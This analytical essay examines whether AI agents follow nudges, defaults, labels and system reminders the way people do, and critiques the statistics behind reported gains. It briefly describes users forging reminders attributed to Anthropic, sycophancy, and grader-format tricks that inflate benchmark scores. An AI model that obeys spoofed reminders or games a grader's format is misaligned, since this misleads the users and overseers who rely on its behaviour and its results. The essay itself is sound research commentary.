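Anthropic still used the long-conversation reminder in November 2026. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the reminder among six kinds of reminder or warning, including ones about ethics and cybersecurity. The document describes the reminder's purpose as helping Claude keep its instructions but doesn't give its current wording, so the passages that annoyed users in 2025 may have changed.

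Adding reminders to the user's message also creates a security risk, because a user can type a fake reminder in the same place and attribute it to Anthropic. The prompt therefore instructs Claude to be cautious about such text, especially when it encourages behavior that conflicts with Claude's values. OpenDev's reminders also arrive in the user role, so they could in principle have the same weakness.

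### Conflicting and outdated instructions

Reminders and standing rules accumulate as developers fix one problem after another. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the engineer Thariq Shihipar describes finding contradictory instructions within single requests to Claude Code. One was to leave documentation as appropriate, and another was not to add comments. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but had to reason more about the conflict.

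Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the deleted text repeated instructions about tools because earlier models sometimes needed the repetition. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 also warns that detailed instructions written for older models can lower the quality of Fable 5's work.

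The unchanged scores show that most of the text was unnecessary for those tests, not that it did harm. Some of the old rules were meant to prevent rare disasters, such as deleting a user's files, and an ordinary coding evaluation could easily miss a small increase in such accidents. A developer who removes a safety reminder because average scores stay the same should therefore test for the accident it was meant to prevent.

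## Do agents respond for the same reasons as people?

Agents probably respond for only some of the same reasons as people. People keep defaults because it saves effort, because they take a default as advice, and because they start to treat it as theirs. Of these, only taking a cue as advice easily applies to a language model agent. Agents may also follow cues because their training taught them to comply with text. Most experiments recorded only what agents chose or earned, and very different processes can lead to the same result.

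### Why people keep defaults

The simplest explanation for why people keep defaults is effort. Changing a default takes a click, a form or a phone call, and working out what you would prefer takes thought. *Default pull* lists inattention as a separate cause, since someone who never opens the letter announcing their default will keep it. Default effects in people can be as large as any in the agent experiments. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* studied public drug insurance for low-income elderly Americans and estimated that 96% followed the new default when something outside their control changed their default plan.

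People may also read a default as a recommendation. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving and concluded that defaults work partly because a policymaker's choice of default can reveal what the policymaker favors. On this account, someone who keeps a default may be acting on a hint, which is sometimes a good one.

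*Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) tested another explanation, that people treat the default as something they already have. Participants imagined that a contractor had fitted 18 light bulbs in their home and would swap them for another type with no labor charge. Old-fashioned bulbs cost $9 for the set and efficient ones cost $54. The share of participants choosing the old-fashioned bulbs was 43.8% when those were already in place and 20.2% when the efficient ones were.

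Participants also listed their thoughts before choosing, and tended to list more reasons for the installed bulb and to list them earlier. Those who agreed that the contractor seemed to want a certain choice were no more likely to keep the default, but people often can't report why they chose something. In a second experiment, the slower half of participants kept the default about as often as the faster half (62.3% and 56.9%), so haste doesn't explain the effect.

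In a third experiment, the researchers controlled the order in which 126 people listed their reasons. When participants first listed reasons favoring the installed bulb, the default shifted choices by 39 percentage points. When they first listed reasons favoring the other bulb, the shift was 7 points and not statistically significant. Dinner and colleagues conclude that reversing the order eliminates the default effect. But if order fully explained the effect, reversing it should have led people to favor the other bulb. The effect only shrank, which suggests that having a bulb already installed also influenced choices in some other way. The researchers doubt that any single cause explains defaults everywhere.

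### What could carry over to an agent

People have a reason to avoid extra clicks because each one takes some of their time. An agent has no such reason, unless its training or instructions favor short runs. Inattention also explains an agent's choices poorly, because a default takes effect when a person does nothing, and an agent working on a task always takes some next action. However, an agent instructed to select one product per category may treat that part of the task as done if it finds a product already selected.

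An agent can treat a default as advice without having human psychology. Models learn from text written by people, and on many real pages the preselected option is the popular or recommended one, so they may learn to treat defaults as recommendations. A researcher could test this by telling some agents that the default was chosen at random. If those agents kept it much less often than the others did, the others were probably using it as a hint.

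The ownership explanation seems to require a sense of loss, but the order in which an agent considers reasons could matter without one. A model writes its reasoning one word at a time, and each word depends on the words before it. If it starts with the merits of the preselected coffee, the rest of its reasoning depends partly on them. Asking the agent to start with the other coffee would test this, as in the light-bulb experiment. The grocery experiments described earlier ran neither test.

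### Weighing information against its cost

The basket game comes from a general theory of nudges that covers defaults, suggestions and discounts. *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* uses a "resource-rational" model, which assumes that people decide as well as they can, given that thinking and looking things up take effort. At each step, a person can get one more piece of information or stop and pick an option.

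An earlier paper by the same team, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, uses a simple version of the decision rule that looks only one step ahead:

net gain = expected value of the best option after looking − value of the best option now − cost of looking

The chooser looks wherever the net gain is largest and stops when no net gain is positive. According to Callaway and colleagues, this rule behaves much like the best possible strategy and explains people's clicks nearly as well as that strategy does.

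Suppose three types of prize are worth 16, 13 and 1 points, and each basket is equally likely to hold 4 or 6 of each type. (The real game allows 0 to 10.) Before the player opens anything, every basket is worth 150 points on average. If the player opens a cell in the 16-point row and finds 6 prizes, that basket is now worth 166, a gain of 16. If they find 4, they pick another basket and still expect 150. The expected gain is therefore half of 16, or 8 points. Here are the results for all three rows, at the normal cost of 3 points per cell and the discounted cost of 1:

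| Value of the prize | Expected gain from one cell | Net gain at 3 points | Net gain at 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 13 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

Without a discount, the player should start with the 16-point row. If only the 13-point row is discounted, its net gain rises to 5.5, so the player should start there. A discount on the 1-point row should change nothing, because its cells still aren't worth opening. In the model, a nudge changes the net gain from a piece of information, and it changes the chooser's behavior only if that change is large enough.

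Information is also worthless if it can't change the choice. Suppose the player estimates that one basket is worth 166 points and the others 150. Opening the first basket's 13-point cell would change the estimate to 179 or 153. Both are above 150, so the player would choose that basket either way and has no reason to open the cell.

The recommended basket affects the player's beliefs as well as their costs. It gives the player free information about one basket, which makes further search less worthwhile. Always accepting the recommended basket earned nearly as much as the best possible search would, so the model can explain why people accepted it so often without assuming they were lazy.

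### Nudges computed from the model

A designer can use the same model to choose a nudge. Callaway and colleagues describe three possible goals: making a certain choice more likely, improving the choice, or improving it while saving effort. A seller with the first goal would make the product's strengths easy to find. The researchers pursued the third goal, and their participants made better decisions with fewer clicks.

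Cherep and colleagues gave a later version of these "optimal" nudges to the eight older models in their preprint. Each round had five baskets and five types of prize, with six cells already open. In some rounds, all six were chosen at random. In others, three were chosen at random, and the other three were either those with the most extreme values or those that the model of human choice predicted would help most.

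People earned 162.7 points with random cells, 169.8 with extreme ones and 174.5 with optimal ones. Earnings rose in the same order for o3-Mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and both Claude models. With optimal cells, o3-Mini earned 180.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 176.5, neither significantly different from people's score. GPT-4o matched people when the cells were random but earned significantly less when they were optimal, as did four of the other models.

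The models that performed as well as people still searched differently. The researchers compared how many cells people and models opened in each round, using a measure that is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Every model differed significantly from people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest, at 0.27, which means that for some number of cells, the share of rounds in which that many or fewer were opened differed by 27 percentage points between the model and people. For o3-Mini, the top earner, the measure was at least 0.31.

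Higher earnings are weak evidence that these models weigh information as people do, because a player who never opened a cell and picked the best-looking basket would also earn more when someone had chosen the visible cells well.

A better test is whether a player responds sensibly to costs, and several models failed it. GPT-4o Mini paid to open far more cells than was worthwhile, and Gemini 1.5 Pro started with the discounted row even when it was a poor guide. The theory could still hold if each model had its own hidden cost of thinking. That might fit GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rarely opened anything, but GPT-4o Mini opened so many cells that its cost would have to be negative.

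### Trained to go along

Developers train models to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly. A known side effect is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Cherep and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be one cause of the models' sensitivity to nudges, and Halimeh and colleagues also point to training, but neither team tested its explanation.

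The idea that agents follow nudges to go along with the user fits the random suggestions best. "Consider basket 6" is phrased as an instruction, and a model trained to be helpful might treat it as one. The idea fits the grocery task less well, because the user asked the agent to select "your preferred product in each category" and expressed no opinion about brands for the agent to agree with. It would explain that task's results only if models tend to go along with any cue in their context, whoever put it there.

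Some results contradict even the broader explanation that agents have a general tendency to comply. Gemini 1.5 Pro at first declined every recommended basket unless it had seen examples of human play, and o3-Mini accepted most early suggestions but few late ones.

Training can change how a model responds to messages. The small coding model that Luo and colleagues trained on examples of following reminders became much more likely to act on new ones. But those reminders were close to instructions, so the result may not extend to labels and preselected boxes. A direct test would compare one model's choices in the same shop before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions.

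### When following a cue makes sense

The main objection to calling agents biased is that they may be using the only evidence they have. Responding to a nudge shows inconsistency only if both versions of the page contain the same information. In *Rational Choice in Context*, Sher, McKenzie and colleagues (2022) argue that details that seem incidental often add information. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher make a similar point in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust* about defaults, which someone usually chose for a reason.

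In the grocery, the agent followed the satisfaction label in 98% of its choices, but that doesn't show that it put much trust in the label. An agent that knows nothing else does best by following even a weak hint every time. Suppose the label is right 55% of the time about which of two products the user would prefer. An agent that always follows it will be right 55% of the time, while one that follows it in only 55% of its choices will be right 50.5% of the time.

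Halimeh and colleagues describe such cues as spurious, but no agent in their shop could have known that the label was uninformative. Nor could the agents in Allouah and colleagues' experiment have known this about the random badges. An agent can lose a user money even when it draws a reasonable conclusion from the information it has.

The stronger reply comes from cases where the player can see from the page that a cue is worth little. In the basket game, the value of every prize is visible. A suggested basket with eight prizes worth one point each is hardly better than any other, yet Claude 3 Haiku took the suggested basket in 99% of rounds. The player can also work out from the visible numbers that the discount on a nearly worthless row should be ignored. A mistake there loses only a point or so, but the visible information is enough to identify it as a mistake.

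Switching to a worse basket after a late suggestion is more ambiguous. "Worse" refers to the basket's true total, including cells the player hadn't opened, so some of those switches may have been reasonable guesses. People have the same difficulty with hidden cells, and they accepted the recommended basket equally often whether or not it was really the best.

Inference is therefore a good explanation for the effect of the grocery labels, but it doesn't explain all of the older models' behavior in the game. It could explain more of the behavior of the newer reasoning models, which followed random suggestions about as often as people did.

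### Fast and slow thinking

Halimeh and colleagues interpret their results through dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking. They class defaults as automatic nudges, which work on people who don't stop to think, and social labels as reflective nudges, which work only if someone takes in the information. They used an agent with reasoning off to represent fast thinking and one with high reasoning to represent slow thinking. They predicted that reasoning would weaken defaults and strengthen labels, and on average it did both.

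They claim only that agents' observable behavior resembles people's, not that agents have two systems of thought. The inference account also predicts this pattern. A preselected box provides little information and a satisfaction label provides some, so a model that examines the page more carefully should rely less on the box and more on the label.

The basket game helps distinguish the two accounts. Halimeh and colleagues list suggested alternatives among the reflective nudges, so on their theory reasoning should make random suggestions more effective, but with GPT-5 it made them less effective. This makes sense if reasoning helps a model judge how useful a piece of information is, since the random suggestions were often of very little use.

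Defaults also had a stronger effect on the three smaller models than on the larger ones, whatever the reasoning setting, with odds ratios of 15.9 and 4.6. Labels had a stronger effect on the larger models, with an odds ratio of 108 compared with 17.6, although figures that high are unstable because some models followed the label every time. So a larger model can look "reflective" even with reasoning off. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that overriding a default requires the model to form a preference for something else, which larger models may do better. They didn't predict the differences by model size and treat them as tentative.

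The theory also fits the people in the original grocery experiment less well than it fits the agents. People who enjoyed effortful thinking differed only slightly and inconsistently from the others in their responses to the nudges. *Nudges for Thinkers* rejects the usual view that people are lazy and largely unaware of their own reasons. If that criticism is right, a match between agents and the theory is weak evidence that agents resemble people.

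### Wording that affects machines more than people

If agents and people used the same features of a page for the same reasons, a change that helped one choose should usually help the other. Frey and Ethayarajh's study of Etsy suggests that a change can help one without helping the other.

They had GPT-5 Mini select or pass on each listing, then trained a smaller model to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text. They balanced the sample so that, without the text, each decision was as uncertain as a coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty. The text removed 0.645 bits of that uncertainty for listings from before ChatGPT's release, and 0.143 bits more for later listings. With the text, the smaller model typically gave GPT-5 Mini's actual decision a probability of about 78% for the earlier listings and 86% for the later ones.

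People recruited online judged listings from both periods and estimated how well someone else could predict their choices from the text. Usable information changed by −0.015 bits in the newer listings (interval −0.044 to 0.014). This suggests little or no loss for human shoppers, though it relies on people's estimates of their own predictability. Spending per buyer on Etsy also stayed fairly stable.

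A few checks support the idea that sellers' wording changed in a specific way. When the researchers had GPT-5 Mini rephrase older listings, the measure rose by only 0.019 bits, so AI-polished prose doesn't fully explain the increase. The measure didn't change for drug descriptions, which follow standard templates, or for categories such as art, where buyers tend to dislike AI. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* reports that "junk" and "scarce" made the model's decisions easier to predict, while "cheery" and "radiance" made them harder to predict, so the words involved are not an obvious sales pitch.

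The study can't show that sellers were steering agents. A listing can also become more predictable because the model rejects it more reliably. The data were all collected in November 2025, so they include only the older listings that survived until then, which may differ from newer ones in other ways. The timing is also odd, because the measure jumped within months of ChatGPT's release, when the chatbot couldn't yet browse live listings. It then declined, and rose again after ChatGPT gained a search function in late 2024. Among listings the model would select, each extra bit was associated with 82% more reviews in the later period, but only 15.5% more after the researchers accounted for the seller and the age of the listing.

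The study does show that text can become considerably more informative to a model with no measurable change for people. However, Cherep and colleagues report on the ABxLab website that when they repeatedly edited product images to shift the choices of models that process pictures, the edited images also swayed people. A seller who tunes a page for agents may therefore influence human customers too.

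## How far can the agent results be trusted?

Chance can't explain the large effects of defaults and labels in the simulated shops, but it could explain most of the gains from reminders. Even the large effects come from a handful of models, and usually from one wording of each nudge. Critics of the human research raised concerns about small samples, misleading averages and unpublished failures. The same concerns apply to the agent research, and the models may also have been trained on descriptions of the experiments they take part in.

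### Seven more tasks out of 85

The headline gain in *Remember When It Matters* was 8.3 points on Terminal-Bench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 32 of 85 tasks without reminders and 39 with them. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of that difference is:

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares completed without and with reminders, and n is the number of runs in each arm of the experiment. The result is 7.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of 23.

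A similar formula gives the number of runs needed in each arm:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 reflects two conventions, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| Effect to detect | Change in share | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Default in the grocery, high reasoning | 50% to 86% | 23 |
| Sonnet's gain on Terminal-Bench | 37.6% to 45.9% | 550 |
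| Opus's gain on Terminal-Bench | 43.5% to 45.9% | 6,700 |
| Average government nudge, from Sonnet's baseline | 37.6% to 39.0% | 19,000 |

With 85 runs per arm, a true gain of 8.3 points would reach statistical significance only about one time in five. The grocery experiment had far more runs than it needed, with 600 agents for each combination of nudge and reasoning setting. A small experiment can be enough if the effect is large. In Serval's counting test, which had only 20 runs per arm, the reminder cut failures from 15 to none.

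### What pairing changes

The calculation for Terminal-Bench is too harsh, because both arms attempted the same 85 tasks. Some tasks are so easy or so hard that the agent gets the same result either way. A paired analysis sets those aside and looks only at the tasks where the two arms differ. Seven more tasks succeeded with reminders, but that total could come from many different splits:

| Completed only with reminders | Completed only without | Chance of a split this uneven if reminders do nothing |
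|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 9 | 2 | 6.5% |
| 13 | 6 | 17% |
| 20 | 13 | 30% |

Meta's paper doesn't give the split, but research on repeated runs allows a rough guess. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. An unchanged agent's score typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If an agent's chance of success on a task is p, two runs have different outcomes on that task with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance of the agent's score is the average of p(1 − p) across the tasks, divided by 500. Two runs of the same agent would therefore have different outcomes on 2 × 500 × 0.015², or about 22%, of the tasks.

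On Terminal-Bench, that would be about 19 of the 85 tasks, which makes a split of 13 to 6 plausible. The standard error would then fall from 7.5 points to about 5. Detecting a gain of 8.3 points would take about 250 runs per arm, or three passes through the tasks, and detecting 1.4 points would take about 9,000. Pairing therefore roughly halves the number of runs needed, but the published result would still be inconclusive.

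The same randomness makes individual transcripts less convincing. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which a model produced the same first 93 tokens and then diverged, even though its randomness was set to zero. One run continued with "Let me search" and failed, while the other continued with "Let me check" and succeeded. An agent that succeeds after a reminder might therefore also have succeeded on a second try without one.

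Differences in computing resources or benchmark version can also be mistaken for a nudge's effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between the setups with the most and the fewest resources. Snorkel AI reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 12.1 points higher on version 2.1 than on version 2.0. To measure the effect of a reminder, a study therefore has to run the agent with and without the reminder on the same version and the same kind of machine, not compare its scores with somebody else's published baseline.

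### Thousands of runs, six models

Halimeh and colleagues ran 3,600 agents, but on only six models. Their main statistical analysis allows for differences between runs but doesn't treat the six models as a sample from a larger group. Its narrow margins of error therefore show how much the results would vary if someone ran the same six models again, and are much less informative about other models.

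We can get a rough idea of the wider uncertainty by counting each model as one observation. The figures below use the estimated shares for each model from the grocery experiment:

| Effect | Average over six models | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Default, reasoning off | +40 points | 34 to 47 |
| Default, high reasoning | +31 points | 12 to 50 |
| Change in the default's effect with high reasoning | −9 points | −24 to 5 |
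| Change in the label's effect with high reasoning | +2 points | −1 to 6 |

The default's effect is still clear, even with a sample of only six models. It is unclear whether reasoning weakens defaults and strengthens labels, because most of the drop in the default's effect comes from one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Even these ranges may be too narrow, since the six models include two from each of three companies, and models from the same company are probably similar.

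Testing more models would help with this, but more runs of the same models wouldn't. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on well-known cognitive biases and collected 2.8 million responses. Between 17.8% and 57.3% of the responses were consistent with a bias, depending on the test. That study concerns answers to questions, and nobody has yet tested nudges in a shop on close to 45 models.

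Projecting a trend from older models to newer ones is also risky. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models experiments originally designed for people. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers about preferences became more like people's, while their answers about beliefs were often rational. Choosing a brand of coffee is mostly a matter of preference, and judging whether a random suggestion is informative is mostly a matter of belief, so newer models might improve at one and not the other. Providers also change models without renaming them, which is a separate risk.

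### One wording of each nudge

Most of these experiments also tested only one wording of each nudge. The grocery's label mentioned customer satisfaction, and no second version made the same claim in other words. Cherep and colleagues wrote two lines for several kinds of nudge in their shop, but the lines in a pair usually differ in content. For example, one authority line named Wirecutter and the other mentioned unnamed experts. If the two lines have different effects, the cause could be the information rather than the phrasing.

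The best evidence on how much such choices matter comes from a test of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran the test on models in 2,430 ways, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. A score of 0 means the number had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1. A researcher could have picked a few reasonable combinations and reported either that models anchor like people or that they don't anchor at all.

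The questions varied as well as the wording. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that one model ignored the number when the question was about a fact it knew, and nearly copied it when the quantity was invented. Some of Vaccaro's spread therefore probably comes from the questions. But Bose also describes a study by Pagliaro of eleven biases in eight models. For most of the biases, the choice of prompt added more uncertainty than ordinary statistical error did. By that standard, the published margins of error for a single label or reminder are too small.

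Different wording could change the exact size of the grocery effects but is very unlikely to remove them, since the label and the preselected box both worked on all six models. But the effect of a reminder that adds only 2 or 3 points could easily double or disappear with another phrasing.

### Models that know the experiment

Language models learn from text that describes famous psychology experiments and their results, so a model could simply behave the way those descriptions say participants behaved. Bose tested this with several experiments, including Solomon Asch's study of conformity. In Asch's study, participants compared the lengths of lines after several people secretly working with him had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of participants went along with the group.

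Bose gave models the same task, with five scripted participants who answered wrongly. In some trials, the prompt named the Asch experiment, and in others it presented a routine group task. Bose also wrote a version with invented strings of symbols in place of lines, which the models were less likely to have seen. There were 120 trials for each combination:

| Model | Task | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
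|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | Lines | 0% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Invented symbols | 0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Lines | 0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Invented symbols | 0% | 0% |

In many of the answers where gpt-oss-120B gave the group's wrong answer, it first stated the correct length. Llama conformed only when the prompt also described it as warm and cooperative. With that description, it followed the group in 46% of trials with lines but only 4% with symbols, as we'd expect if it was recalling the original study.

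Bose acknowledges that naming a conformity experiment to the model may work as an instruction to conform. Bose didn't try a false name, such as calling the same task an anchoring study. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model can recognize a study without being given its name. Bose ran most of the other experiments on gpt-oss-120B alone.

Bose's models almost never conformed unless the prompt named the experiment, which is mildly reassuring about the grocery results, since the grocery's instructions never mentioned nudges. Unlike the line task, though, the choice between two brands of coffee has no obvious right answer, so partly memorized research on defaults could more easily sway a model there. Recognizing a default could also make a model more likely to reject it. Researchers could check whether recognition matters by naming the nudge experiment in some runs and selling invented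 products in others.

### Lucky versions and missing failures

Published results can mislead even when every number is correct, because researchers may have tried other models and prompts first and needn't report them. Another attempt with a model takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas another human study requires recruiting and paying participants. Vaccaro gives the example of researchers who test GPT-4, Claude and Gemini but report only the GPT-4 results.

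Programmers who refine a reminder until the score improves face the same problem. Suppose someone writes 20 useless reminders and tests each once on 85 tasks. Given the randomness estimated above, a single score has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so the best of the 20 will seem to help by nearly 7 points on average, which is close to Meta's gain for Sonnet. There is no evidence that Meta chose its reminders this way, but the size of the gain alone can't rule it out.

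Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, observed this kind of selection in automated systems that rewrite an agent's prompts or saved instructions and keep the versions that score higher. On Terminal-Bench, two of these systems recorded gains that grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points. When the researchers retested the same versions with eight runs per task, the results ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. They also collected 171 comparisons from nine papers on such systems. The new method led by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the comparisons included an estimate of random variation.

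Larger gains can also mislead, because an agent can score higher just by formatting its answers correctly. Zeng and colleagues examined the biggest reported improvements and found that adding one sentence to the original prompt typically reproduced 90% of the gain. The sentence often told the agent to use the only answer format that the grading program accepted. After the researchers fixed the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A reminder can raise a score in the same way, so it helps to check whether the agent's work improved or only its formatting.

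Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, prompts, models and planned analysis before they collect data. Critics reply that this has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that cheap repetition makes it easy to try many versions without reporting them all. Researchers could still explore first and then register only the version that worked, so Vaccaro's template asks for a history of earlier tests, which depends on their honesty. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem either, because others can repeat the final experiment but can't see the abandoned ones.

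Null results appear in this field, mostly in papers whose main finding is positive. Scarcity messages had no clear effect on two of the three models in one shopping study, and Bose found that money already spent on a project made no difference to whether gpt-oss-120B continued it. Bose also released the data from two experiments that didn't work as intended. But nobody appears to have published a meta-analysis of nudges in agents, so there is no pool of results to correct for publication bias, as researchers have done with the human studies. Unpublished failures matter less for the grocery result than for the results on reminders. They might show that other models or shops respond differently, but they couldn't explain away a shift of 30 points or more in the models already tested.

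### A better test of reminders

A sound test would randomly assign each run to one of these arms:

| Arm | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| No reminder | Gives the baseline for this model, harness and benchmark version |
| Irrelevant message of equal length | Separates the reminder's content from the effect of any extra text |
| The reminder | Measures the effect of the intended message |
| The same content in several other wordings | Shows whether the effect depends on one phrasing |
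| The reminder repeated a varying number of times | Shows whether more copies help, stop helping or do harm |
| The reminder withdrawn partway through | Shows whether any effect outlasts the messages |

The irrelevant message has to arrive when the reminder would. To arrange this, the harness can record when a reminder is due in every arm, including the arm that never gets one. Researchers can then compare what agents in each arm do next.

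An experiment should also randomize how many times it repeats the reminder. Comparing an agent's responses to the first and twentieth copies within a run would confuse fatigue with the difficulty of the later steps. Old reminders normally stay in the context after the harness stops sending new ones, so a study of withdrawal needs one version that leaves them there and another that deletes them. If the effect survives deletion, it probably comes from work the agent has already done, such as a test it wrote after the first reminder.

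Tests of reminders should also include some wrong ones, such as an outdated file path or a false customer record. An agent that follows correct and incorrect reminders equally often is only as reliable as the software or model that writes them. These tests could borrow the design of *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), which combines helpful and misleading hints with weak, medium and strong wording, across 972,000 responses from nine models.

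Every arm has to run on each model version separately, with its own baseline. To detect a 3-point gain in a paired analysis, each arm would need about 2,000 runs per model, or roughly 12,000 for all six. That is a fifth of what Bjarnason and colleagues ran, although their open models were cheaper than the best commercial ones. The arm with several wordings would need more runs to give a separate result for each wording.

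Measuring the behavior that the reminder is meant to change takes far fewer runs. If the reminder is to run the tests after every edit, researchers can count how often the agent does so. Zeng and colleagues found that one measure of this kind, whether an agent's checking commands left error messages visible, had 13 to 57 times less random variation than the final pass-or-fail result. But an agent that checks its work more often doesn't necessarily complete more tasks. Researchers could use the behavioral measure to choose a wording, then test whether that wording improves task completion, using tasks that played no part in the choice.
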